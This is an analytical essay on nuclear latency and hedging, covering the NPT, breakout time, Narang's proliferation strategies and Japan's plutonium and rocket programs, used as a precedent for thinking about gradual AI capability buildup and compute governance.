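# Nuclear Latency and Hedging as a Comparison for Gradual AI Capability Buildup

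## What can a state build without building a bomb?

Nuclear latency is the technical ability to make nuclear weapons fairly quickly without having made them. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that developed the capacity to build a bomb between 1939 and 2012, only 10 of which went on to acquire an arsenal. Forecasters in the 1960s had feared that dozens of states would have nuclear weapons. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, found that many governments had instead reversed their programs, restrained them, or kept the option open without using it. Levite gave most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged them to hold back, and warned that some could still change course.

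Researchers now draw on nuclear history to think about artificial intelligence. Several American developers openly aim to build AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains why a foreign government might fear for its country's survival if the United States built it well before everyone else. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record and sorted them into four categories, none of which is latency: early governance of a new technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The recurring episodes are the wartime race to the first bomb, the failed postwar plans for international control, Cold War deterrence, and nuclear treaties.

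If AI capability builds up by degrees, with no agreed finishing line, states that spent decades partway to a bomb may be a better precedent than states that built one. A nuclear test is hard to hide. American and British aircraft picked up radioactive traces on paper filters within weeks of the first Soviet test. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that anything so clear will mark the arrival of an AI that surpasses people in every field, and expects recognition to come slowly and in stages. Contributors to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AI matches people across the board or from the race itself. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, already apply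 the idea of nuclear latency to AI. They want Europe to acquire "AI latency", the ability of a state without a leading model of its own to build an adequate one quickly if a foreign supplier cuts it off. Whether the nuclear record supports that comparison depends on what states built and how much of it had an ordinary civilian purpose.

### The parts of a weapons capability

A state that wants a usable nuclear weapon needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), a device that can make the material explode, and a missile or aircraft to carry the device. The material is the hardest of these to get. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes the scarcity of fissile material as the main constraint on building nuclear weapons.

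The first bomb program also spent about 21 times as much on making fissile material as on the laboratory that designed the bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists spending through the end of 1945 as about $1.19 billion for the uranium enrichment complex at Oak Ridge, $390 million for the plutonium works at Hanford, and $74 million for the laboratory, Los Alamos. Part of that gap reflects wartime hurry, since Oak Ridge ran three different enrichment methods side by side, which a later program would not need to do. But making the material has remained harder than designing the bomb.

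Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with slightly different masses. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is no use for a bomb. Because the two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, a plant has to sort them by their tiny difference in mass. The usual machine today is the gas centrifuge, which spins a uranium gas at high speed. One centrifuge achieves very little, so operators connect many and pass the gas from stage to stage. Power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, some research reactors use 20 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent.

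Most of the enrichment work comes early, which is not obvious from those percentages. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Assuming for simplicity that a plant loses none of the 7, it must remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel, another 140 to reach 20 percent, and only about 27 more to reach 90 percent. Effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but it follows the same pattern. A country that makes its own reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the sorting that a bomb requires, using the same kind of machine.

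Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it forms inside a reactor as uranium absorbs neutrons. Used fuel contains plutonium mixed with leftover uranium and highly radioactive waste, and reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium from the rest. The chemistry is well established, and separating two different elements is easier than separating two isotopes of the same element. The radiation makes the job demanding, because workers must handle the fuel remotely behind heavy shielding.

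Enrichment makes reactor fuel, and reprocessing recovers usable uranium and reduces the waste a country must store, but a nuclear power program doesn't have to do either at home. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2018) points out that the world already has more enrichment capacity than its reactors need, that a country with a small program would pay less for imported fuel than for a plant costing billions, and that burying used fuel is cheaper than reprocessing it. Some countries still reprocess, and according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), civilian reprocessing is why the world's stock of separated plutonium, about 550 tons in 2022, keeps growing while the stock of highly enriched uranium slowly shrinks. A domestic plant is therefore a reason to ask questions about a government's aims, and economics alone will not answer them.

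The second part, turning the material into a working weapon, is called weaponization. It draws on skills that any industrial country has, but it is much harder to pass off as civilian work, and analysts watch it closely for signs of intent. Iran, for example, greatly expanded its enrichment after 2019, but American intelligence agencies maintained in 2025 that it was not building a nuclear weapon and that its leader had not revived the weapons program he suspended in 2003. This account comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

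A state is most likely to already have the means of delivery, since air forces and missile forces exist for conventional war. Iran's suspended program was meant to arm the Shahab-3, a missile already in its arsenal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?* reports, based on satellite images, that Iran repaired several missile sites quickly after American strikes in June 2025 and its nuclear sites more slowly. Owning a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead is therefore weak evidence that a government wants one.

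### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows

Nearly all of this building takes place under the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it has built since.

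Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from handing nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Article II contains the central promise of all other parties, which is not to receive nuclear weapons, "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, or seek help in making them. Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as a state keeps to the first two articles.

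The treaty does not contain the words "enrichment" or "reprocessing". It does not limit how highly a state may enrich uranium or how much plutonium it may separate, it does not define "manufacture", and its binding articles place no limit on missiles or bombers. A member can therefore lawfully acquire the hardest part of a weapons capability, provided the purpose is peaceful and inspectors have access.

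Article III governs that access. It requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Each state declares its full inventory of the relevant material, and inspectors check the declaration against what they find. This process can miss material or plants that a state never declares. To narrow that gap, the agency offers an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives it stronger powers to look for undeclared activity. By October 2024, 155 states had signed one and 143 had brought it into force. Even with full access, inspectors can establish only whether material has gone missing, not why a government wanted the plant.

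Members can also leave the treaty. Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. In principle, a government could build up its capability while complying with the treaty, then withdraw and keep it. Preventing this would take an amendment, which needs the approval of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states. There is little sign of such agreement. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) describes how the members' conference deadlocked over Iran in May 2026, after earlier conferences had failed in 2015 and 2022.

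### Capability, policy and time

The law permits so much that a state's ability to build a bomb is weak evidence that it intends to. Latency, as defined above, refers only to that ability. Nuclear hedging is a deliberate policy of keeping the option open without building a bomb.

Japan is the usual example of latency. Ward-Jackson and McBride call it the clearest case because it has a large civilian nuclear industry, a substantial stock of separated plutonium and the industrial capacity to make weapons quickly, yet remains formally non-nuclear. An observer can establish this from facilities and stocks without knowing what Japanese governments intended. Determining whether they were also hedging requires separate evidence.

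Yugoslavia is an example of hedging. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, a senior commander, warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and added that whether it had to do so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". The country had reactors and one small reprocessing facility near Belgrade. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann treats the warning as a plain attempt to gain influence from the mere prospect of a bomb. Yugoslavia had far less to work with than Japan has but was much more open about what it might do, so a state's policy can go further than its capability would suggest, or less far.

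Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence estimates, and many later academic studies, listed states as seeking the bomb when they had little or no desire for one, because analysts inferred the motive from nuclear activity. If Levite is right, some of the restraint that puzzled later scholars did not occur, because a few of the governments that "gave up" the bomb had not been trying to get it.

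The third idea needed here is breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb after deciding to do so. It depends on the state's enrichment capacity and on the size and purity of its starting uranium stock. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent. Those limits kept its breakout time at a year or more. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week", far shorter than the three months' notice a state must give to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

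Breakout time is the time needed to produce enough material for a weapon, though people often take it for the time needed to finish one. In 2015 American intelligence thought Iran would also need about a year for weaponization, which it could do while producing the material. In April 2022 a State Department official still gave about a year for that work, although officials had by then cut the estimate for the material to as little as a week. The top American general said "several months" in 2023, without explaining the figure. So estimated breakout time shrank about fiftyfold, while the estimated time to a weapon fell much less, and perhaps not at all. The estimates also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, even though American officials had thought it more likely to use secret ones. Since the strikes of June 2025 and February 2026, and the withdrawal of inspectors, nobody outside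 Iran can say with much confidence how close it is to a weapon.

A state can use a short breakout time to send a message. For several years Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent but no further. Robert Kelley of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quoted in Scientific American, read this as a political signal that Iran had gone as far as it could without making weapons-grade material.

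### Two ways of studying the subject

Bomb-decision studies treat the bomb as a yes-or-no matter, examining whether and when states start, pursue or complete a nuclear weapons program, and what distinguishes those that do. The alternative is to treat capability as a level that rises and falls, and to study what changes it and what effects it has. Lodgaard's review of Fuhrmann's book on latent deterrence describes a simple version with two levels below the bomb. A state has partial latency when it can produce fissile material only in laboratory quantities, and full latency when it can produce enough for at least one weapon.

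The choice of measure matters for a case like Iran. If American intelligence is right that the weapons program stopped in 2003 and did not resume, a researcher who records only whether a state is pursuing a bomb would write "no" for Iran every year from 2004 to 2025, and would miss most of what alarmed other governments in that period. A researcher who records breakout time would see it held at a year and then fall to a week.

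Still, the yes-or-no approach has an advantage, because a first test or a government order to build a weapon is a definite event that historians can often date. Levels of latency are harder to define. At a 2014 workshop that the Wilson Center hosted with Los Alamos National Laboratory, specialists could not agree on whether latency even needed a precise definition. Levels also leave out politics unless someone adds it. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan faults his own field for ignoring the technology that determines how fast a state can get the bomb, and technical writers for ignoring the politics that determines whether it can organize itself to do so.

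### Terms for the AI side

In the comparison with AI, a frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Training gives a model its abilities. A computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model performs well on large amounts of data or on set tasks. A training run is one such process, from start to finished model. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

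People who want regulation see compute as the closest thing in AI to fissile material. Hatz notes that proposals modeled on nuclear controls focus on the supply of advanced chips, much as nuclear controls focus on uranium and plutonium. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips with devices that would let a large new training run proceed only if several states approved it.

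The last term is internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model it has not released. A company might, for instance, use an unreleased model to write its software or help with its research. The public sees only the models that developers release, so a developer's capability may be greater than outsiders can tell.

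## What is nuclear hedging, and how can it be told from a civilian program?

Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (winter 2002–03) placed hedging between two strategies that scholars already recognized: pursuit, in which a state works toward a bomb, and rollback, in which it gives up the attempt. With only those two categories, a scholar must classify a government that slowed its program as having given up and one that kept its laboratories open as still trying, though both may have been preserving the option to build a bomb while putting off the decision.

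The idea demands a lot of evidence. Levite found a surprisingly large number of documented reversals, but warned that biases and gaps in the data might have skewed earlier findings. Construction records can't settle the matter, because a hedger's plant looks much like a pursuer's. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, later spelled out what a researcher would have to find in the most advanced cases, which they call threshold states. These are states that could have at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. Such a state has a program to acquire the parts. It also has an intention to get that far and, at least for now, no further, a plan for turning the parts into weapons quickly, and some idea of how to use its position for political gain. Outsiders can observe much of the program. The rest exists mostly in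 the heads and files of a few officials. (Levite and Dalton reserve the word "latency" for capability that a state builds up with no thought of a weapon, which is narrower than the sense defined above.)

Levite argues that an outside power such as the United States could still influence hedging governments because they had not decided whether to build nuclear weapons. He therefore made buying time the key component of a strategy against the spread of these weapons. During a year's delay, a government may fall, a threat may recede, or an ally may make a better offer.

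Some governments seem to have wanted an American offer in return for giving up weapons work. Levite and Dalton describe how Italy drew American attention to the weapons work it was doing with France and Germany. Italy eventually left that work and joined NATO's nuclear sharing, under which the United States keeps nuclear weapons in allied countries for their forces to use in wartime. American influence worked, but Italy's program may have existed partly to attract it. In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, and both pressed it to stop. South Africa still went on to build a handful of weapons in secret.

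By 2019 Levite had come to doubt some of the evidence used in this debate. In his chapter in Pilat's *Nuclear Latency and Hedging* (2019), he explains why analysts saw weapons intent where there was little or none. He thinks they seldom seriously considered other motives for nuclear activity, even when it looked plainly aimed at a bomb, and that most of those motives fall far short of a determination to have one.

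This weakens part of the earlier argument, because the United States can't have talked a government out of a bomb it never wanted. His point about time holds up better. Weapons programs take many years to mature, which gives outsiders a chance to learn what is driving them and try to change it.

### Narang's decision tree

Most research on the spread of nuclear weapons is about why states want them. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), Narang, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how states try to get them and identified four strategies: hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit. His 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb* divides hedging into three kinds and arranges the resulting six strategies as a decision tree. The table gives the answers that lead to each strategy, with an example country. A dash means that the question no longer matters.

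| Strategy | Acute threat? | Formal guarantee from a great power? | Agreement at home on getting a bomb? | Too strong for others to stop? | Sheltered by a major power? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hedging | No | – | – | – | – | Argentina |
| Insurance hedging | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | West Germany |
| Hard hedging | Yes | No | No | – | – | Switzerland |
| Sprinting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | – | Soviet Union |
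| Sheltered pursuit | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Pakistan |
| Hiding | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | South Africa |

Narang starts with the state's security. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022) explains that a state with no acute threat should settle into technical hedging. It develops technology that would be useful for a weapon but goes no further, which Narang sums up as "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". On this account, a dangerous new enemy would move Argentina out of technical hedging.

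Narang expects a threatened state with a formal great-power ally to shorten the time it would need to build a bomb, as insurance in case the ally fails to protect it. He describes this position as "explicitly not now, but explicitly in the future if X happens", where X is usually the loss of the ally's protection. *Seeking The Bomb* (Switzer, 2024), a review of Narang's book, describes how West Germany built up a strong civilian nuclear industry partly for this reason, and used its position to get the United States to lend it nuclear weapons. Japan is Narang's other main example.

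If a threatened state has no such ally, its strategy depends on domestic politics. Without broad agreement at home on getting a bomb, the state becomes a hard hedger, with the position "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". Switzerland and Sweden both faced the Soviet Union from outside NATO and kept working toward a weapon until the late 1960s. According to Switzer, they held back because they could not settle whether a bomb would deter an attack or make their position less stable, not because of technical trouble or foreign interference. A hard hedger can therefore move closer to a bomb if its politicians come to agree, even if nothing changes abroad.

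Once they agree, Narang no longer calls the state a hedger. It has decided to build a bomb and now has to keep others from stopping it. A few states were too powerful to stop, so they sprinted. Pakistan found shelter because, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States cared more about fighting the Soviets than about Pakistan's program. Other states have to build in secret. Switzer counts ten that tried, of which only South Africa succeeded.

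A change in one answer doesn't lead a state directly to a bomb. If West Germany had lost its American security guarantee, it would still have needed domestic agreement to build one, and without that agreement it would have become a hard hedger. A technical hedger that acquired an enemy might also gain an ally. Thompson (2021), in *An Analysis of Nuclear Acquisition Theory Hedging Strategies*, notes that Narang's 2017 article identified 47 strategies across 29 states, so changes of strategy were common.

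*A look at how countries go nuclear, and why some do not* (Dizikes, 2022) reports that Narang's model correctly classifies more than 85 percent of the historical cases, but Switzer doubts that the theory is as rigorous as it looks. It covers only states that have decided to seek a bomb, presumably because they feel threatened, yet one of its variables is whether they face a threat. It also relies on whether a formal pact exists, though a pact matters only if the protected state believes in it. And Narang admits that he has no general theory of how domestic agreement forms. If a researcher infers a lack of agreement from a state's restraint, the explanation for hard hedging becomes circular.

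India is a good test of the scheme's flexibility. Dizikes lists it among the sprinters, but India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and probably did not begin manufacturing weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s, by Levite and Dalton's account. Narang can handle this by dividing India's history into periods with different strategies, though the political scientist Gaurav Kampani has challenged the milestones he uses. Such divisions make the scheme more accurate, but they also give the researcher more room to make the case fit.

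### One plant, several possible reasons

If a country with a few power reactors opens an enrichment plant and lets inspectors in, its leaders may want the option of building a bomb. Taiwanese officials were explicit in the 1970s and 1980s that they wanted to come within reach of one.

Another government might build the same plant because it does not trust foreign suppliers to keep its reactors running. It may accept the extra expense, as it might when subsidizing a steel industry. The armed forces could be involved without wanting a bomb. Levite (2014), in *Criteria for the Assessment of Undeclared Nuclear Weapons Development*, points out that many activities essential to a weapons program can also be explained by conventional arms work, scientific research, or military uses of nuclear technology other than weapons. Submarine reactors are one such military use.

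A nuclear program can also advance through institutional momentum, because an atomic energy agency has a budget, a staff and a next project. Levite and Dalton think that technical staff may go further than officials have authorized or even know. Scientists may also oversell their work to get it approved, as Iraqi scientists appear to have done when they promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically feasible. From outside, the result can look like a national plan even if the country's leaders never made one.

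Finally, the leadership may not have decided whether it wants a bomb. A plant can satisfy both ministers who want one and ministers who don't, since each side can tell themselves that it leaves their preferred course open. Narang, who counts undecided states as hedgers, told Dizikes that researchers neglect those "that don't know if they want it yet".

This last case is hard to classify if hedging means a deliberate policy. A cabinet that funds a plant because it can't agree about the bomb barely has a policy. Levite and Dalton allow for choices that are neither formal nor explicit, which seems realistic, since governments often act without a settled plan. But a looser definition covers more programs and makes it harder to show that any one of them was not hedging. Motives also change. A plant that one government built for fuel can become a weapons option under the next, even if the plant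 itself stays the same.

### The charge of hindsight

Some scholars think that proliferation experts start from the bomb and read its history backward. *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas 2011) examines the political authority of American experts since the 1960s and argues that they have maintained a biased reading of history, which limits new thinking about policy. A more basic objection, from the political scientist Itty Abraham, is that conventional policy analysis cannot deal with the ambivalence of nuclear power (*Who's Next?*, in the Indian journal Economic and Political Weekly). If so, it may be a mistake to look for a reactor's true purpose, because its builders could have wanted electricity, prestige and a possible weapon all at once, without ranking them.

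India's nuclear behavior can be explained in more than one way. After its first nuclear test, India waited more than two decades before testing again in 1998, while campaigning for disarmament and refusing to sign the treaties against nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons. An analyst of hedging would see a state keeping open the option to build weapons. *The search for a scientific temper* (2010) instead explains the same behavior through India's postcolonial identity. The dates of the tests fit both explanations, so only evidence about what Indian leaders thought could decide between them.

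Shaw admires Narang's book but raises a problem with its method that may be more damaging. Narang studied states that had explored getting a bomb and left out the majority that never seriously considered one, including some that invested heavily in nuclear technology. Without civilian programs for comparison, a researcher can't know how many of the supposed marks of hedging also appear in countries that wanted only electricity.

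This objection applies most strongly to technical hedging. Thompson describes a technical hedger as a country with peaceful nuclear capabilities and no clear ambition to get weapons, which also fits a country with a civilian program. It is hard to think of evidence that would count against the claim that a country's position is "implicitly not never".

Narang would reply that the bias is in the opposite direction. He told Dizikes that hedging has dropped out of the literature because scholars concentrate on the states that get the bomb. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, finds latency hard to define but does not doubt that it is real, since countries close to building a weapon do seem to gain some power to deter.

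The better reply to the skeptics is that some officials described the policy themselves at the time. Besides the Taiwanese, many South Korean politicians now call for "nuclear latency" and say openly that they mean the ability to develop nuclear weapons. In 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared his country's position to having already made a car's engine and gearbox. Such remarks reveal a weapons option without the need for hindsight. They establish that hedging exists, though not how common it is. The case for insurance hedging is the strongest, because a government may state the condition under which it would build weapons, as Japan did when it let the United States know that it would go nuclear without an American guarantee. The case for technical hedging often rests on the equipment alone, and there the skeptics' argument is stronger.

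### How far each sign can be trusted

When leaders' statements don't help, analysts can start by asking whether a plant makes economic sense. Poor economics is weak evidence of hedging for an ordinary enrichment plant, because governments overpay for many things. The evidence is stronger the less civilian demand there is for the product. Levite and Dalton note that enriching uranium beyond 20 percent and making or casting uranium or plutonium metal have few legitimate peaceful uses today. In their view, Iran's large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent had no plausible commercial purpose. Still, such a stock is better evidence that a government wants the option of building a weapon than that it has decided to build one.

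How strongly military involvement suggests hedging depends on what the military is doing. A navy that helps pay for a reactor may want nuclear-powered submarines. Experiments that use explosives to compress heavy metals are much harder to explain without a nuclear weapons purpose, because one type of nuclear bomb sets off its core this way.

States that prepared nuclear tests went on to do different things, even though such preparation looks like the clearest sign of a weapons program. South Africa was preparing its test site before it had produced any highly enriched uranium, and it later built weapons. India exploded its device and then waited. Brazil prepared two shafts, presumably for a "peaceful nuclear explosion", meaning a nuclear blast used for civil engineering. Latin America's treaty on a nuclear-weapon-free zone expressly allowed such explosions. Brazil never used the shafts and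 never acquired a bomb. Dizikes gives Brazil as an example of technical hedging, the mildest kind, but the shafts don't fit that label well unless they belong to a different phase of the country's history.

Secrecy is also ambiguous, because any country has good reason to guard its centrifuge designs and protect nuclear material from theft. Hiding a whole plant from inspectors is far more serious, particularly when the government has promised to declare it, but a state could do so either to hedge or because it has decided to build a weapon. Openness doesn't prove that a program is civilian either. Levite and Dalton suggest that a threshold state might place its program under inspection to support the claim that it reached the threshold legitimately.

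Documents are the best evidence of intent, but they usually become available too late to help, since governments may keep them closed for decades. They can also mislead, because a memorandum records what one office wanted, which may not be what the government decided. A historian who took the Iraqi scientists' promises at face value would misjudge how close Iraq was to a bomb. Leaders may overstate their aims to gain bargaining power or hide them to calm opposition at home. Salehi's remark about the car may also be exaggerated, since a country that wants others to be cautious has a motive to boast.

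Thompson tries to get around the secrecy by using public records of military disputes and alliances instead of technical milestones. These records are much easier to check, but they can show only that a country had a reason to hedge, and many countries with a reason may not have hedged.

Since no single sign is reliable, Levite and Dalton recommend looking at the whole pattern. To the inspectors' check that a state's declaration is correct and complete, they would add three tests:

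- **Compatibility:** whether the scale, order and justification of each activity suit its stated purpose.
- **Cohesion:** whether separate activities fit together into a known route to a bomb.
- **Consistency:** whether the program has the usual features of a civilian one, such as arrangements for safety, environmental protection and liability.

The last test is useful because a lack of plans to insure a power program or make it safe suggests that the program may have another purpose. The method also partly addresses the skeptics' concerns, since analysts using it assume that peaceful nuclear activity is legitimate and look for what doesn't fit.

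It can't remove the judgment involved. Levite and Dalton observe that foreign assessors usually come from countries with nuclear weapons and tend to measure other programs against their own experience, which may be decades old. Political leaders then play the findings up or down. And even when a pattern clearly points toward a bomb, analysts may learn from it how much is still missing but not whether anyone intends to supply it. American intelligence faced this problem with Iran during the Biden administration. Once Iran had reached the threshold, the seriousness of the threat depended mainly on how one read its leaders' intentions.

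### Deniability without concealment

In 2007 Israeli jets bombed a reactor that Syria had built to a North Korean design. Syria was what Narang calls a hider, a state that depends on others not finding its plant. A hedger can show its plant to inspectors, let them measure what it makes, and still deny that it wants a bomb, because the doubt is about what the plant is for. Better satellites and wider inspections make hiding harder, but they do little to resolve that doubt, especially if the government itself has not decided on a purpose.

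Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty knowingly left room for hedging, because some states would not have renounced nuclear weapons unless they could keep the option of building them in an emergency. A leader can therefore put off the decision to build weapons for years and, if the program becomes too costly or dangerous, back out without admitting that it was meant to keep that option open.

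However, a hedger that wants concessions from an ally or caution from an enemy needs them to suspect that it might build a bomb. If everyone believed its denials, it would gain only the option to build one. An insurance hedger gives up some deniability on purpose, because its warning can't keep an ally loyal unless the ally notices it.

The ambiguity also shrinks as a state gets closer to a weapon. Reactor fuel has an obvious civilian use, near-weapons-grade uranium has hardly any, and a finished bomb core has none. Levite and Dalton think a state that has made cores and other weapon components has arguably passed the threshold, even if it has never assembled them. A hedger can thus choose how much deniability to give up, whereas a state that hides its program may lose all of it at once. Some states do both, running an open enrichment plant while secretly working on the weapon itself. If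 others discover the secret work, they are likely to reinterpret the open plant as well, including the years when it may really have been for fuel.

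## How did Japan come to hold most of what a weapon needs?

Japan's nuclear power program began under the Atomic Energy Basic Law of 1955, which limits nuclear research and development to peaceful purposes. A year later, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission adopted its first long-term plan, which already aimed to reprocess used fuel at home and burn the plutonium in fast-breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume. Hughes (2007), in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)*, explains that this appealed to a country worried about its energy imports because uranium came from politically stable countries and plutonium recovered in Japan would hardly count as an import. Other governments saw the same appeal in the 1960s but later gave up the idea.

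Japan's first power reactor, bought from Britain, began supplying electricity in 1966. By 2007 its 54 reactors met 29 percent of the country's electricity demand. A reprocessing plant opened at Tokai in 1977, after the United States, which had a say over fuel of American origin, agreed to let it run. In 1992 a commercial centrifuge plant for enriching uranium opened at Rokkasho, in northern Japan. It makes reactor fuel and has never met more than a small part of Japan's needs.

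Rokkasho also has a much larger reprocessing plant, with a planned capacity of 800 tons of used fuel a year. When Hughes wrote, it was due to open in 2007, but apart from test runs in the 2000s it has not operated. In March 2026 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected construction to finish by March 2027 and the plant to start up and recover at most 0.6 tons of plutonium in the following year. nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a reposted Japan Times article from September, describes repeated postponements and a reprocessing policy with no clear way forward. The Tokai plant is being decommissioned, so Japan has no reprocessing plant in operation.

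Much of the plutonium came from British and French plants, which Japanese power companies paid to reprocess their used fuel. The reactors that were supposed to burn it fell behind schedule, so the stock grew. The Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) put the stock at 44.4 tons at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tons in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France. Japan neither separated nor used any plutonium that year, and the amount held in Japan rose by 1.3 tons only because a shipment of finished fuel arrived from France. Official policy since 2018 has been to reduce the stock, but the Japan Atomic Energy Commission projects that it will fall to 43.6 tons by March 2028 and then rise to as much as 45.0 tons a year later, as the Rokkasho reprocessing plant starts up.

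The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the 9.9 tons in Japan would be enough for more than 1,200. But most of this plutonium is in mixed oxide (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium for reactor fuel, and a weapons program would first have to separate the two. This is easier than reprocessing used fuel because fresh MOX is not intensely radioactive. About a third of the plutonium consists of isotopes that do not readily sustain a chain reaction. A bomb made from such material is harder to design and less predictable, though American weapons experts consider it possible.

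The rockets came from a separate program with scientific aims. In February 1970, University of Tokyo researchers put Japan's first satellite into orbit on the Lambda-4S, a solid-fuel rocket. Solid fuel suits missiles because they can be stored fueled for years and launched at short notice. The Lambda flew largely without guidance, partly because guidance looked too military. Its successors, the M-V and the Epsilon, carried satellites and space probes. *Japan's Nuclear Latency* (Albessard, 2022) identifies the space program and the extraction of plutonium as the two policies that lead many observers to suspect Japan of hedging.

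### What officials and their advisers wrote

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Within seven weeks Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics, had written a confidential report on it for the Cabinet Research Office, an intelligence agency. *Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration* (Kishi, 2018) identified 17 such studies from 1963 to 1970. Wakaizumi advised against building a bomb because he thought Japan could not afford an arsenal large enough to face China and the Soviet Union alone. But he wanted Japan to keep the latent ability to build one in case it became unavoidable, and to demonstrate that ability through nuclear energy and satellites launched on Japanese rockets.

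This is almost a definition of hedging, and Japan later did both things. But it had planned its fuel cycle eight years earlier, so the plan can't have come from this advice. Kishi thinks the report probably influenced diplomacy. In January 1965 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato assured President Lyndon Johnson that Japan would not build nuclear weapons, and Johnson promised to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Sato does not seem to have been firmly opposed to the bomb. According to the American record that Hughes cites, he also told Johnson that if the Chinese communists had nuclear weapons, the Japanese should have them too.

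In March 1967 two more advisers, Teiji Yabe and Kiichi Saeki, met Sato. They seem to have given him a report that opposed a Japanese bomb because building one would signal distrust of American protection. That December Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan will not possess, produce or admit nuclear weapons. Kishi thinks the advice may have shaped the principles but can't prove it.

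The best-known study came from four scholars and writers who began meeting in January 1968. The first part, on technology and cost, appeared that September. They found that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs relatively easily, but not a useful nuclear force. A modest force would cost 61.2 billion yen a year for ten years, then about $170 million, and a small but high-performance one would cost more than three times as much. The second part, from January 1970, rejected the bomb on strategic grounds. Half of Japan's population and its main industries lay in one coastal corridor, so the damage from even one hydrogen bomb would be intolerable. Unlike France, Japan also faced two nuclear opponents, and it had no diplomatic relations with one of them.

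When a newspaper revealed this study in 1994, many readers took it for secret research on a bomb. Kishi thinks that impression was misleading, because one of the four published the second part in a book within months. The technical half was also a poor guide for anyone who wanted a weapon. It considered plutonium from the British reactor, which Japan could have used only by defying its safeguards agreement with Britain. An American study from the mid-1960s was based on a more practical route, a new reactor running on uranium free of safeguards, but the Japanese group did not explore it.

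The strongest evidence that Japan deliberately kept the option of building nuclear weapons is a 1969 Foreign Ministry paper. A committee of deputy directors-general from every division of the ministry met once or twice a month from May to September to draft a basis for 1970s foreign policy. They wrote that Japan would not hold nuclear weapons for the present but should "always maintain the economic and technological potential to manufacture a nuclear device", and should not let others restrain it. The newspaper Mainichi Shimbun revealed the paper in August 1994, and a spokesman declined to discuss its contents, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Decision To Ensure Nuclear-Arms Potential Revealed*. An official who helped prepare the paper told Hughes that the idea had significant support in the ministry and in parliament.

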